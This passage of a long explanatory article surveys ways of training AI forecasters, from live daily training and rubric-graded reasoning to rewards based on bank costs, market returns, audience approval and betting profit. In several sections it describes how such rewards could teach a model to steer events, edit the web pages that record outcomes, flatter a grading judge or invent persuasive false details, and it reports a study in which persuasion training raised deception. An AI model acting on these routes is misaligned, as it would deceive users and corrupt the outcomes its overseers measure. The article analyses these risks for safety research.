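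Live training prevents this kind of leak because nobody has written the answer yet. In the daily cycle run by Han and colleagues, the system stores each attempt in full, including the searches and their results. The reward arrives the next evening, so it can apply to the searches as well as the forecast. Each day, the model makes four attempts at each of 500 questions drawn from 72 websites.

Over eight days, the researchers trained three small models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They tested the nine saved versions of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day, so differences in question difficulty could not explain the results. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from one version to the next. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not seen in training, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.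 The study doesn't compare training on live questions with training on archived ones, so it shows that models can learn from delayed rewards, but not that they learn more this way than they would from old questions.

The cycle also wasted about 36% of the questions. The system discarded them because a late website or a postponed event left no answer available the next evening.

Models that search can also copy forecasts they find online, because a reward for accuracy doesn't penalize copying. Han and colleagues didn't stop their models from looking up odds on prediction markets, and they leave the effect of this to future work. ivy0 found that a model trained to predict the prices of busy markets improved quickly on those questions but did poorly on others, and suspects that the model had learned to find good forecasts online instead of reasoning. A model that relies on copying is less useful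 to customers whose questions no market covers, and they probably need a forecaster most.

### When live training could reward influence

In a replayed archive, nothing the model does can change the answer. If the event is still open, whether the model can change the answer depends on the system. Training could reward influence only if the model had a way to reach the outside world, such as an email account, a trading account or readers for its forecasts, and if somebody or something responded strongly enough to change the result before the question resolved.

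Forecasts can most easily help cause the outcomes they predict in markets. Suppose a fund asks a model whether a thinly traded share will close above $10 tomorrow, and buys heavily whenever the model gives a high probability. The purchases push the price up, which makes a close above $10 more likely. If the model is then trained on the fund's results with a plain Brier score, the training reinforces the high forecast.

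A model could also change the recorded answer without changing the event. Live systems take outcomes from websites, so a model that could edit one of those pages could improve its score by making the page match its forecast.

| Condition for rewarding influence | *AlphaBet* | Han and colleagues | Forecaster that publishes or trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event still open when the model acts | No | Yes | Yes |
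| Model can reach people, markets or records | No | Can only send search queries | Yes |
| Others respond to its forecasts | No | No audience described | Often |
| Result enters the training reward | Yes, but it is already fixed | Yes | Only if the developer trains on it |

Han and colleagues' system therefore has an open event and a reward that depends on it. It lacks a channel and an audience, and its models can hardly affect tomorrow's temperature or the price of pork with a search query. But channels and audiences are ordinary product features. A company that used the same daily cycle and sold its forecasts to traders would have all four elements without changing the reward.

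Xu and colleagues say that existing evaluations have not established such effects, because some only simulate trading on historical data and others have yet to report results. They are more definite that broad tool permissions can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert, and they cite a study in which agents chose tools with more access than the task required. Limiting a forecaster to read-only tools is therefore a sensible precaution, whether or not it has learned to influence events.

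### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the result

Some developers avoid waiting for results by having another model grade the forecaster's work against a rubric, a list of criteria for good reasoning. UniPat AI does this for its forecaster, EchoZ. Like Han and colleagues, the company uses open questions on a daily cycle, but it bases the reward on the grades for reasoning instead of event results. The company calls this "Train-on-Future", according to Machine Heart's *Echo*. BriefGlance's *AI Super-Forecaster* reports that Automated Rubric Search scores the reasoning on dozens of dimensions. UniPat AI claims in its own press release (2026) that EchoZ outperformed human traders on Polymarket.

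*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes a rubric for a forecaster that researches in stages. At the end of each stage, the forecaster writes a summary of its evidence and current probabilities, then clears everything else from its working text. A judge model, which is not given the outcome, grades each stage on its searches, treatment of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. Each category has three criteria, each worth up to two points, and the reward is the share of available points earned, from 0 to 1. A serious violation, such as inventing a fact, earns −1 instead.

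The argument for using the rubric is that results are slow and noisy. The paper examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. It concludes that results can't reveal bad reasoning. But the finding also weakens the case for the rubric, because if these errors don't make forecasts worse, removing them shouldn't make forecasts better. With only 30 questions, though, the comparison may have been too small to detect the harm.

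The paper also proves that a rubric can give the same average training update as the final result, with less noise. This holds only if the grade for each stage matches, on average, the reward the forecast will eventually earn. If the judge systematically overrates some kind of argument, training will teach the forecaster to make that kind of argument, and more data won't correct the bias.

The resulting 35-billion-parameter model did well. The table shows its Brier scores on the ordinary scale.

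| Version | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Original model working in stages | not reported | 0.193 |
| Also trained on examples of staged research | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Also trained on rubric grades, with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Also trained on rubric grades, with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |

Most of the improvement on the Polymarket questions came before the rubric was used, though the rubric mattered more on ForecastBench. The comparison doesn't include a copy of the model trained on event results, so it doesn't establish which reward is better.

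A rubric reward doesn't measure accuracy, because it doesn't compare the forecast with what happened. Suppose the evidence supports 0.3 and the model makes a careful case for 0.45. A Brier score would penalize the error by 0.0225 on average, but a judge who found the case reasonable could give it full marks. The model learns to produce research that the judge approves of, which will usually, but not necessarily, be good.

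This removes the model's incentive to steer events, even if its forecasts are public, because event results don't affect its reward. It creates a different safety risk, because the model can increase its reward by influencing the judge, much as a model trained on customer ratings can by pleasing customers.

Work on rubric rewards in other fields addresses the risk that models will score higher without giving better answers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) checked its models for answers that satisfied the wording of a criterion without any substance or exploited a judge's known biases, such as a preference for length. It found no systematic decline in quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) deducts up to half a point for very long answers. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) warns that when one model both writes the rubric and does the task, its grades can rise without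 any improvement in the work. To address this, it trains the rubric writer on verified results.

The same solution would make sense for forecasters, but it would bring event results back into training. If a developer kept whichever rubric best predicted success on published forecasts, and some of those forecasts had influenced events, the rubric could favor reasoning that influences events. So removing results from the forecaster's reward is not enough if the developer still uses them to choose the judge's rubric.

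### Whether a trained searcher is an agent

A model that only reads a prompt and answers with a probability such as 0.3 is at the bottom of the scale of agency that Xu and colleagues use. The model in *AlphaBet* is well above it, because it chooses its searches, writes programs and decides when to stop, and training has shaped all of these choices to improve a score. The term "accuracy-only" therefore describes the reward but no longer implies that the system is not an agent.

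Accuracy training on replayed questions rewards a forecaster for acting to learn about an event, but not for acting to change it. ivy0 argues that a superhuman forecaster built this way would be safer than a general agent, because it could remain "read-only" until it gave its answer and because training would have rewarded it only for predicting what will happen. A developer can keep the forecaster read-only by restricting its tools. Its training history is harder to rely on, because a model rewarded for accuracy may have learned to look for leaked answers, and nobody knows in advance how that habit would carry over to a setting where the model could affect the outcome.

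ivy0's own plans also show how easily the reward could change. The later training questions include personal decisions, such as "If I do X, will I regret it?", and the essay proposes training models to predict what users would have been happy with after following their advice. With records of past decisions, that can be an accuracy reward. If users follow the model's own advice and their later satisfaction becomes the training signal, it is an effect reward, and the model can gain by changing what people want.

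Bengio's design would put the search decisions in ordinary program code and leave the predictor with no memory between questions. Training a model to search moves those decisions into its weights, where an auditor can't read them, and giving it a notebook adds memory between questions. On present evidence, developers would lose little accuracy by staying closer to Bengio's design. The notebook brought no improvement in *AlphaBet*, and better searching accounted for only about a fifth of the gain in its test with saved articles. Developers could lose more if researchers find a way to credit early notes for later scores, because memory and planning would then contribute more to accuracy.

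## Experiments that reward the results of decisions

Some researchers have trained models on the results of acting on their outputs. Most of these models flag fraud, rate shares or write sales pitches, and are not full AI forecasters. But the experiments give some idea of how much rewarding usefulness can improve the results of decisions and how it affects honesty, which experiments that reward accuracy can't show.

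### A bank's costs as the reward

Golgoon and colleagues at U.S. Bank trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to spot card fraud. It reads coded records of card payments instead of text. They first used the log score to train it to predict each customer's next payment, including whether that payment was fraudulent. They then fine-tuned it on what its decisions would have earned or lost.

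A cost matrix represents the bank's interests by giving a payoff for each combination of action and outcome. The payoffs depend on the size of the payment, m, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | m − 0.02 | −0.05 − 0.05m |
| Let it through | −m | 0.002m |

For a payment with m = 0.5, catching a fraud earns 0.48, missing one costs 0.5, and blocking an honest customer costs 0.075. The bank should therefore block the payment if the chance of fraud is above about 7%. The threshold is 5% for the largest payments and 23% for a small one with m = 0.1. The study's main comparison uses a model trained for accuracy to supply the probability and a decision layer to apply these thresholds.

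The alternative drops the thresholds during training and treats the model's probability of fraud as its chance of blocking the payment. This makes it a forecast-as-action reward. If the model gives a probability p, it earns

(1 − p) × (payoff from letting the payment through) + p × (payoff from blocking it)

The records show which payments were fraudulent, so the training program can calculate both payoffs exactly and has no need to try out actions.

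As with the flood barriers, this reward is linear in p, so the best p is always 0 or 1. If a payment with m = 0.5 has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, blocking it is better by 0.03 on average, so the best p is 1. If the chance is 5%, letting it through is better by 0.02 on average, so the best p is 0.

Golgoon and colleagues hold the model back with a KL penalty, a charge that grows as its probabilities drift away from those of the original model. They also continue some of the ordinary prediction training. Leaving that second restraint aside, the best compromise under their settings is

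new odds = original odds × e^(d/0.05)

where d is the average advantage of blocking over letting the payment through. If the original model was right, its 10% becomes about 17% and its 5% becomes about 3%. The penalty therefore limits the exaggeration without removing it.

This training can help only by correcting the original model's mistakes. The formula's multiplier is above 1 only when blocking is the better choice, so it never moves a correct probability across the threshold. If the original model had been perfect, the training would have distorted its probabilities without changing any decisions.

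### How much the bank gains

The data consist of 24.4 million card payments by 2,000 simulated customers. About one payment in 900 is fraudulent. The table gives results for customers the model had not seen, averaged over ten training runs. The third column places each method on a scale from blocking nothing to blocking exactly the fraudulent payments.

| Method | Payoff per 1,000 payments | Share of possible gain | Calibration error |
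|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0.19 | 0% | not applicable |
| Accuracy-trained model with thresholds | 1.173 | 70.4% | 0.0003 |
| The same model, recalibrated | 1.204 | 72.6% | 0.0001 |
| Decision-trained model with thresholds | 1.257 | 76.4% | 0.0006 |
| Perfect decisions | 1.58 | 100% | not applicable |

Decision training did better in all ten runs. It earned about $135 per 1,000 payments instead of $123, a gain of $11.80.

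The decision-trained model has twice the calibration error of the model it started from, yet it earns more because it is better at ranking fraudulent payments above legitimate ones. Recalibration, which adjusts probabilities without reordering them, achieved only 37% of the gain in its best version. Golgoon and colleagues attribute the better ranking to the training signal, which gives more weight to large payments.

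They also did three runs without the KL penalty. The probabilities did not collapse to 0 and 1, but the calibration error doubled and the model blocked 0.22% of payments instead of 0.13%. It still earned more than the accuracy-trained model. The ordinary prediction training was still on and the fine-tuning was short, so the model probably stopped well before the end point that the mathematics predicts.

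The gain may not have required a usefulness reward. The decision-trained model received about an hour more training than the accuracy-trained model, and the study didn't test using that hour to train on a proper score adapted to the bank. One such score would multiply each payment's log score by the size of the payment. Because the size is known in advance, honest probabilities would still score best, and large payments would count for more. The study tested three standard ways of giving extra weight to rare frauds, and all three did worse than blocking nothing, but those methods don't account for payment size and they reward inflated probabilities, so their failure is little evidence against a weighted proper score.

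Even a small gain per payment could tempt a large firm. At $11.80 per 1,000 payments, a bank that handles a billion payments a year would earn about $12 million more a year after an hour of training on one graphics processor. The advantage remained when the researchers varied the cost of wrongly blocking a customer from a quarter of the original figure to eight times as much. A real bank might gain less, because the customers were simulated and the test did not cover later years, when fraudsters would have changed their methods.

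The same method did no better than thresholds on two other problems, predicting which customers would leave a bank and which loans would default. Under the assumed costs, the best policy was to act on almost everyone, so better probabilities hardly mattered.

For the safety argument, this is a mild departure from accuracy-only training. The payments are in the past, so the model gets no reward for influencing events, though the bank loses honest probabilities. The current reward ignores how blocking a card affects what the customer and the fraudster do next. Golgoon and colleagues have prepared for an extension that would include these effects, by building a GRPO version of the method that could handle payoffs over simulated future payments. This would be a more serious departure, because it would reward the model for the predicted effects of its own decisions, which the training rule proposed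 by Bengio and colleagues forbids.

### Training on market returns

Recent studies that train models on market data have mostly used a less direct reward than profit, because returns are so noisy. Profit would otherwise seem a natural reward for a model that advises traders.

Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026), in *FinSMART*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label news articles about a company as positive, neutral or negative. The reward depends on how the company's shares moved that day. A positive label is correct if the share price rose and beat the S&P 500 index by more than half a percentage point, and a negative label is correct if the price fell and trailed the index by more than that margin. The model earns 2 points for the right direction and 0.1 for a correct "neutral". It loses 1.5 points for the opposite direction and 1 point for any other mistake.

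These points change what the labels mean. If a marked fall is impossible and the chance of a marked rise is u, answering "positive" earns 3u − 1 on average and answering "neutral" earns 0.1 − 1.1u. "Positive" is therefore the better answer once u is above 27%, which makes the label closer to a recommendation to buy than a forecast that the shares will probably rise.

The reward also differs from trading profit. On one of the two news sites in the study, an article's tone correlated at 0.41 with the same day's market-adjusted returns, but at only 0.03 with the next day's. Iacovides and colleagues therefore trained on same-day returns, which a trader who acts the next morning can't earn, and kept next-day returns for the test.

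In simulated trading from January 2019 to June 2021, the model returned 265%, compared with 110% for a version of the same base model trained on human preferences about tone and 69% for the S&P 500. The model's return is probably overstated. The formula leaves out trading costs, although the portfolio changes daily. The base model also dates from 2024, so it may have learned in training how some companies fared. The correlation between the model's ranking of companies and their next-day returns rose much less, from 0.053 to 0.061. Because the comparison model was trained on human labels, the experiment doesn't show whether a market reward works better than an accuracy reward.

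Retraining the model every six months on new articles raised the simulated return to 406%, which gives a fund a strong reason to keep training it on market results. The simulated trades could not affect prices. But if a large fund traded on the model's labels quickly enough to move prices the same day, those price changes would count toward the next round of rewards, and the model would start being rewarded for the effects of its own answers.

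Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, went further towards rewarding profit and then partly retreated. Their 4-billion-parameter model writes an investment report that ends with one of five ratings, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The reward for an early version, Trading-R0, scored each rating by the share's later return relative to the market, minus a trading cost. Training was unstable, and the model often produced tidy reports with little analysis. The researchers mainly blame combining this reward with rewards for formatting, so the failure doesn't prove that returns are a bad training signal.

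The final version compares the model's rating with a target rating, which is based on the share's price changes over 3, 7 and 15 days, adjusted for its volatility. An exact match earns 1 point. Answering "strong buy" when the target is "strong sell" loses 2.25 points, while the opposite mistake loses 2.

Xiao and colleagues intended these penalties to discourage false optimism, but also penalized "hold" heavily to stop the model from always choosing it as the safe answer. About 38% of the targets are "hold" and 32% are "buy". A model with no information about the share would lose an average of 0.33 points per rating by always answering "hold" but only 0.055 by always answering "buy", so the reward favors "buy" in that case.

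The researchers tested the model on six shares and funds from June to August 2024. It had the highest return of the 13 models on three of the six. On Nvidia it made 8.1%, compared with 7.4% for a version trained only on written examples. Three months is too short to separate skill from luck, and no version was trained on a proper score.

*AlphaPilot* (2026) describes an agent that searches for signals that predict share returns and combines the best ones. Its reward depends on how strongly the combined signal correlates with later returns and how well that signal ranks the shares, not on trading profit. A correlation isn't a proper score, because doubling every predicted return leaves it unchanged. But like an accuracy reward, it compares predictions with outcomes.

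Commercial pressure does not automatically lead developers to reward profit, even where profit is easy to measure. The profit from a single trade is very weak evidence of whether the forecast behind it was good, so developers who want their models to learn quickly have a practical reason to reward something closer to accuracy. A firm with far more data could overcome some of the noise in profits, which would weaken that reason.

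### Changing the stakes without changing the probability

In the fraud study, the bank's costs alter the model's probabilities. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They gave six small language models 200 cases and asked for the probability of an event in each. For example, they described a student who has failed every course so far and asked how likely the student is to drop out. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence and asked for a decision, such as whether to offer the student academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if its probability of dropout is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%.

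Mentioning the stakes shifted the models' probabilities by an average of 16 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, after an adjustment for random variation between answers. The probabilities should not have moved, because the evidence was identical. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just given.

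Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on examples that paired its own earlier probability with the action that probability implies. This training did not use the results of decisions. The shift fell to between 2 and 12 points, including on subjects that the models had not seen in training. Choosing the right action was harder to teach. When the test presented the costs in an entirely new form, such as a bet instead of an insurance policy, the models still chose wrongly 16% to 43% of the time. Versions that wrote out the calculation did much better on familiar forms, where three of the six chose wrongly less than 2% of the time.

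The researchers also trained models to notice when a prompt left out one of the costs. The models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases before training and in 85% or more afterwards. The most reliable system overall used two models, one to check that the problem was complete and another to make the decision.

This training doesn't make probabilities more accurate, because a model that wrongly estimates 30% learns to keep reporting 30%. But a developer could apply it to a forecaster already trained with a proper score. Customers would then get recommendations suited to their own stakes, without anyone having to reward the forecaster for the results of decisions. The study also reveals a weakness in training only for accuracy, since a good score on questions that never mention stakes doesn't show that forecasts will stay the same when a customer explains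 what they stand to lose.

### Rewards from an audience

Effect rewards carry the greatest safety risk, and the clearest experiment with them comes from marketing and politics. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred.

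One training method fine-tuned the model on the winning versions. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Neither rewarded false statements, and the models had instructions to stay truthful. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for claims the source material did not support.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points.

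| Task and model | Gain | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. One social media post raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80. The share of campaign messages with populist language also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

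The size of the effect varies widely. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. The 14.0% rise amounts to about 3 more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's false social media posts rose far more, from about 17 to 49. Llama's false posts became less common, even though its posts became more popular.

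El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist language increased again, by an average of 18% and 19% relative to their starting rates. False claims in election messages did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. El and Zou also did not train a version on randomly chosen messages, so some of the changes may come from fine-tuning in general and not from the audience's preferences.

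The gain in persuasiveness, at least, carried over to real people. Human participants shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), about what the simulation had predicted.

Bargaining provides another effect reward. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a Qwen model negotiates prices with GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller. Part of the Qwen model's reward is its share of the gains from trade. What it writes affects the reward by changing what GPT-4.1 accepts, just as a published forecast can change what depositors do.

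### How far this applies to forecasters

The models in *Moloch's Bargain* were not forecasters, and nothing in their reward penalized false claims. A forecasting company that wanted pleasing answers could limit the damage by including a Brier score in the reward. Suppose customers like high probabilities, and the reward is the negative Brier score plus 0.1 times the forecast. If the true chance is 0.3, the forecast that earns the highest expected reward is 0.35. With a bonus of 0.4 times the forecast, it rises to 0.5. A small reward for approval would therefore cause a small distortion, at least in the probability.

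The written explanation lacks this protection because a Brier score doesn't check whether the reasons given for a forecast are true. A reward for customer approval could therefore encourage invented details in the explanation, as it did in the sales pitches. The results from El and Zou apply most directly here. They are weaker evidence about steering events, because their models only had to influence a reader's choice between two messages. To profit from causing a bank run, a forecaster would have to learn how its forecast changes what readers do and how their actions change the event.

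Some rewards depend on how a text affects its readers but still encourage accuracy. In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues trained a language model to write passages that help readers make good predictions. A simulated reader used each passage to assign probabilities to the answers to related questions, and the model's reward depended on how accurate those probabilities were. Because the questions had fixed answers, the model could increase its reward by informing the reader but not by changing the answers.

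Even this reward can favor a false statement if the reader only partly trusts the writer. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and moves only halfway toward whatever probability the writer states. If the true chance is 30%, the writer has to state 10% to bring the reader to 30%. That helps this reader but misleads anyone who takes the 10% literally. A developer can avoid the problem by scoring the stated probability directly, as an ordinary accuracy reward does.

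None of these studies tests the safeguard directly. A direct test would train the same forecaster with and without an effect reward, then check both versions for steering. Golgoon and colleagues train a model that gives probabilities, but only for events it can't change. El and Zou reward influence over an audience, but their models make no forecasts. A test that combined the two designs would require fairly few resources. Simulated depositors could read a model's forecast of a bank run and decide whether to withdraw their money. One copy of the model would earn a reward when the bank survived, and the other would receive the same amount of training on Brier scores for old questions.

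## Whether accurate forecasters make money without being trained on profit

Profit is the simplest reward for usefulness, because it is a single number that firms trading on forecasts already record. Developers have less reason to train forecasters on profit if forecasters can earn good profits without that training. Trading results from 2025 seemed to be evidence against this possibility, because models that forecast well still lost money.

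### Good forecasts that lost money

Prophet Arena is a benchmark that gives language models recent news and the current prices on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and asks them for probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market prices had 0.187, a difference within the margin of error. But a simulated bettor who followed GPT-5's forecasts got back 94.3 cents for each dollar bet.

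The betting rule staked $1 on every market, however small the disagreement between the forecast and the price. A bettor who used the market's own prices as forecasts got back 89.9 cents per dollar, so GPT-5's forecasts were probably not the main cause of the loss. More accurate models didn't always lose less. Grok 4 had the second-best Brier score of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, but the fourth-best return.

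In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. Training made its predictions more accurate but its simulated trading return worse.

The training reward was 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, so it didn't reward the model for judging how likely or how large a move was. A trader who is right about nine gains of 1% and wrong about one fall of 12% has an accuracy of 90% and loses almost 4%. This is a good argument against rewarding correct labels, but the experiment didn't test a proper scoring rule.

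### Turning accuracy into profit

In July 2026, a group of researchers that included a co-author from Kalshi showed how to bet so that better accuracy leads to profit. Consider a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. Let q be its price and p the forecast. The group's rule for the Brier score is to buy 2 × (p − q) "yes" contracts, or the same number of "no" contracts if the forecast is below the price. The average profit is then

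score gap + (p − q)² − trading losses

The score gap is the market price's average Brier penalty minus the forecast's, so it is positive when the forecast is more accurate. The middle term, the divergence, measures how far the forecast is from the price and can't be negative. A forecaster that is more accurate than the market therefore profits on average whenever trading losses are no larger than the divergence.

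Bet size matters because a forecaster can be better than the market overall without being better on every question. For example, a forecaster might know much more than the market about one event and slightly less about four others.

| | The event it knows well | Each of the other four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Forecast | 0.80 | 0.55 | |
| True chance | 0.80 | 0.40 | |
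| Score gap | +0.09 | −0.0125 | +0.04 |
| Average profit from one contract per event | +$0.30 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Average profit from 2 × (p − q) contracts | +$0.18 | −$0.01 | +$0.14 |

With equal bets, the four small mistakes cost more than the one good forecast earns. Under the Brier rule, the forecaster bets six times as much on the large disagreement as on each small one, so the same forecasts make money. Other proper scores have their own betting rules with the same guarantee.

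Trading costs include fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the rise in price as a trader buys more. Kalshi charges 1.75 cents for an immediate purchase of a 50-cent contract, according to *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026). A forecaster who correctly values that contract at 52 cents therefore keeps an average of only a quarter of a cent. The guarantee is of little use when the forecast is close to the market price or the market has few traders.

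### The test on archived forecasts

The group tested its rule on 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 models, counting a model given a different prompt as a separate model. Each had forecast at least 600 events on Kalshi and Polymarket that had since resolved. The group simulated bets at the prices recorded at the time and assumed the bets would not move them.

The table shows some of the results as percentages of the money staked. The two middle columns add up to the return from the Brier rule.

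| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return, Brier rule | Return, equal bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (better of two prompts) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | +8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (best of three prompts) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 | −3.5 |

Five of the 18 models were clearly more accurate than the market. With the Brier rule, all five made clear profits of 26% to 39%. With equal bets, they would have made only 2% to 9%. That is still better than GPT-5's loss in 2025 under a similar rule, so the models had probably improved, not only the betting.

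The group also tried the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of wealth a bettor should stake to get the fastest long-run growth, assuming the forecasts are right. Used in full, with borrowing allowed, it bankrupted four of the five most accurate models. The fifth made an enormous profit, but the margin of error was too wide for the figure to mean much. Full Kelly betting assumes the forecast is right whenever it differs from the market, so a few confident mistakes can be ruinous. Professional bettors usually stake only a fraction of the recommended amount. A simpler rule based on part of the Kelly formula returned 11% to 18% for the five models, so the Brier rule was the best of those tested but not the only profitable one.

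GPT-5.5 made money with one prompt despite being less accurate than the market, because profit also depends on how a model's forecasts differ from the market's. A developer choosing models by trading return would have preferred GPT-5.5 to Kimi K3, which returned less (4.8%) but came closer to matching the market's accuracy.

The 18 models were general-purpose, and none is known to have been trained on trading profit. Their results show that a model can make money without that training, although they don't isolate the effect of accuracy rewards. *Prediction Market Betting*, from Lightning Rod Labs, gives a more direct example. The company trains forecasters on resolved questions, and it claims that its Foresight-32B made a simulated profit on 251 Polymarket questions while larger general models lost money. The claim comes from marketing material, and the number of questions is small.

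### A month of live trading

The group then let Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with real money for 26 days in April and May 2026. The account grew from $200 to $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return would have been 24%. The model traded in 129 markets and paid $26.31 in fees.

In one market, traders bet on whether the US president would sign any executive orders from 19 to 25 April. A recent order was widely covered in the news that week, and a "yes" contract cost 66 cents. Gemini cut its forecast to 31% because the president had signed that order on 18 April, a day too early to count. The program bought "no" contracts and made $19.23, about an eighth of the month's profit. This profit came from reading the rules and dates carefully, a skill that an accuracy reward already encourages.

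The live program adjusted its bets every two hours, often selling before an event resolved, once the price had moved toward the forecast. A trader who does this can profit when other people start to agree with a forecast, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. If a developer published the forecasts and trained the model on this profit, the profit would be an effect reward, because the model could earn more by persuading other traders.

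### The same forecasts under five trading rules

The rules for turning forecasts into bets can matter as much as the forecasts themselves. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed archived forecasts from their own Polymarket trading system, Raven-Agent, under five different rules, using the same forecasts and prices each time. They valued bets on unresolved markets at the latest price.

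| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 whenever the forecast favors a bet | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same bets, with stakes proportional to the disagreement | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 when the disagreement exceeds five points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on bets that pass Raven-Agent's filters | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same filtered bets, with Raven-Agent's own stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

The second rule closely resembles the Brier rule, but it did worst here. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329 on these bets, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Betting more on larger disagreements magnifies losses when the forecaster is wrong about them. In this case, the decision layer made money by rejecting bets and limiting their size.

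Raven-Agent rejects bets when its data is old, its confidence is low, few people are trading, or it already has too much money on the same event. It then stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, subject to further limits. In one case, the market probability of oil reaching $100 a barrel by the end of the month was 65%, and the forecaster's was 18%. Full Kelly betting would have put 72.5% of the account on "no", and a quarter of that was 18.1%.

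The sample is too small to show that Raven-Agent's rules work in general. When Wang and colleagues added 90 earlier trades and staked $10 on each, the combined return was 5.9%, with a margin of error that included a loss. Still, the gap between −55.5% and +15.9% came entirely from the trading rules. A firm that responded to the loss by training the forecaster on profit might be trying to fix the wrong part of the system.

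### Why the same profit makes a poor training reward

The Brier rule turns accuracy into money, but the profit from it would be a forecast-as-action reward, and training a forecaster on that profit would teach it to exaggerate. The group proposes its rule for betting and does not suggest training on the profit. The calculation below applies the formula to a contract that costs 50 cents when the true chance is 0.6, ignoring trading losses. The last column shows the average growth in the logarithm of a bettor's wealth if the forecast sets a full Kelly stake instead.

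| Reported probability | Contracts bought | Score gap | Average profit | Growth in log wealth, Kelly stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 "no" | −0.03 | −$0.02 | −0.061 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 "yes" | +0.01 | +$0.02 | +0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 "yes" | 0 | +$0.04 | −0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 "yes" | −0.03 | +$0.06 | −0.085 |
| 1 | 1 "yes" | −0.15 | +$0.10 | minus infinity |

Each "yes" contract costs 50 cents and is worth 60, so the model earns more when its forecast leads the program to buy more contracts. An honest forecast of 0.6 earns 2 cents on average, while a forecast of 1 earns 10 cents, although its Brier score is much worse than the market's. The rule guarantees a profit for accurate forecasts, but a less accurate forecast can earn more.

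Rewarding the return per dollar staked would not solve this, because every forecast above 0.5 would earn the same 20% on average.

Rewarding a forecaster for growth in log wealth with Kelly stakes encourages honest forecasts. But without trading costs, this reward is the same as the log score apart from a term that the forecast can't change, so a developer would gain nothing by using it instead of the log score.

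### Agents that choose their own bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also uses growth in log wealth as the reward, but there the model chooses its stakes directly. The researchers gave five language models historical data and bookmakers' odds for the 2023–24 season of English Premier League soccer. The models had to build their own statistical forecasts and bet on each match day. The researchers ran each model five times.

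| Model | Average return over the season | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything. The main cause was poor forecasting. All five models gave worse probabilities than the bookmakers did on the bets the models placed. The odds also included a margin of about 5% for the bookmaker, which a bettor has to overcome to make a profit.

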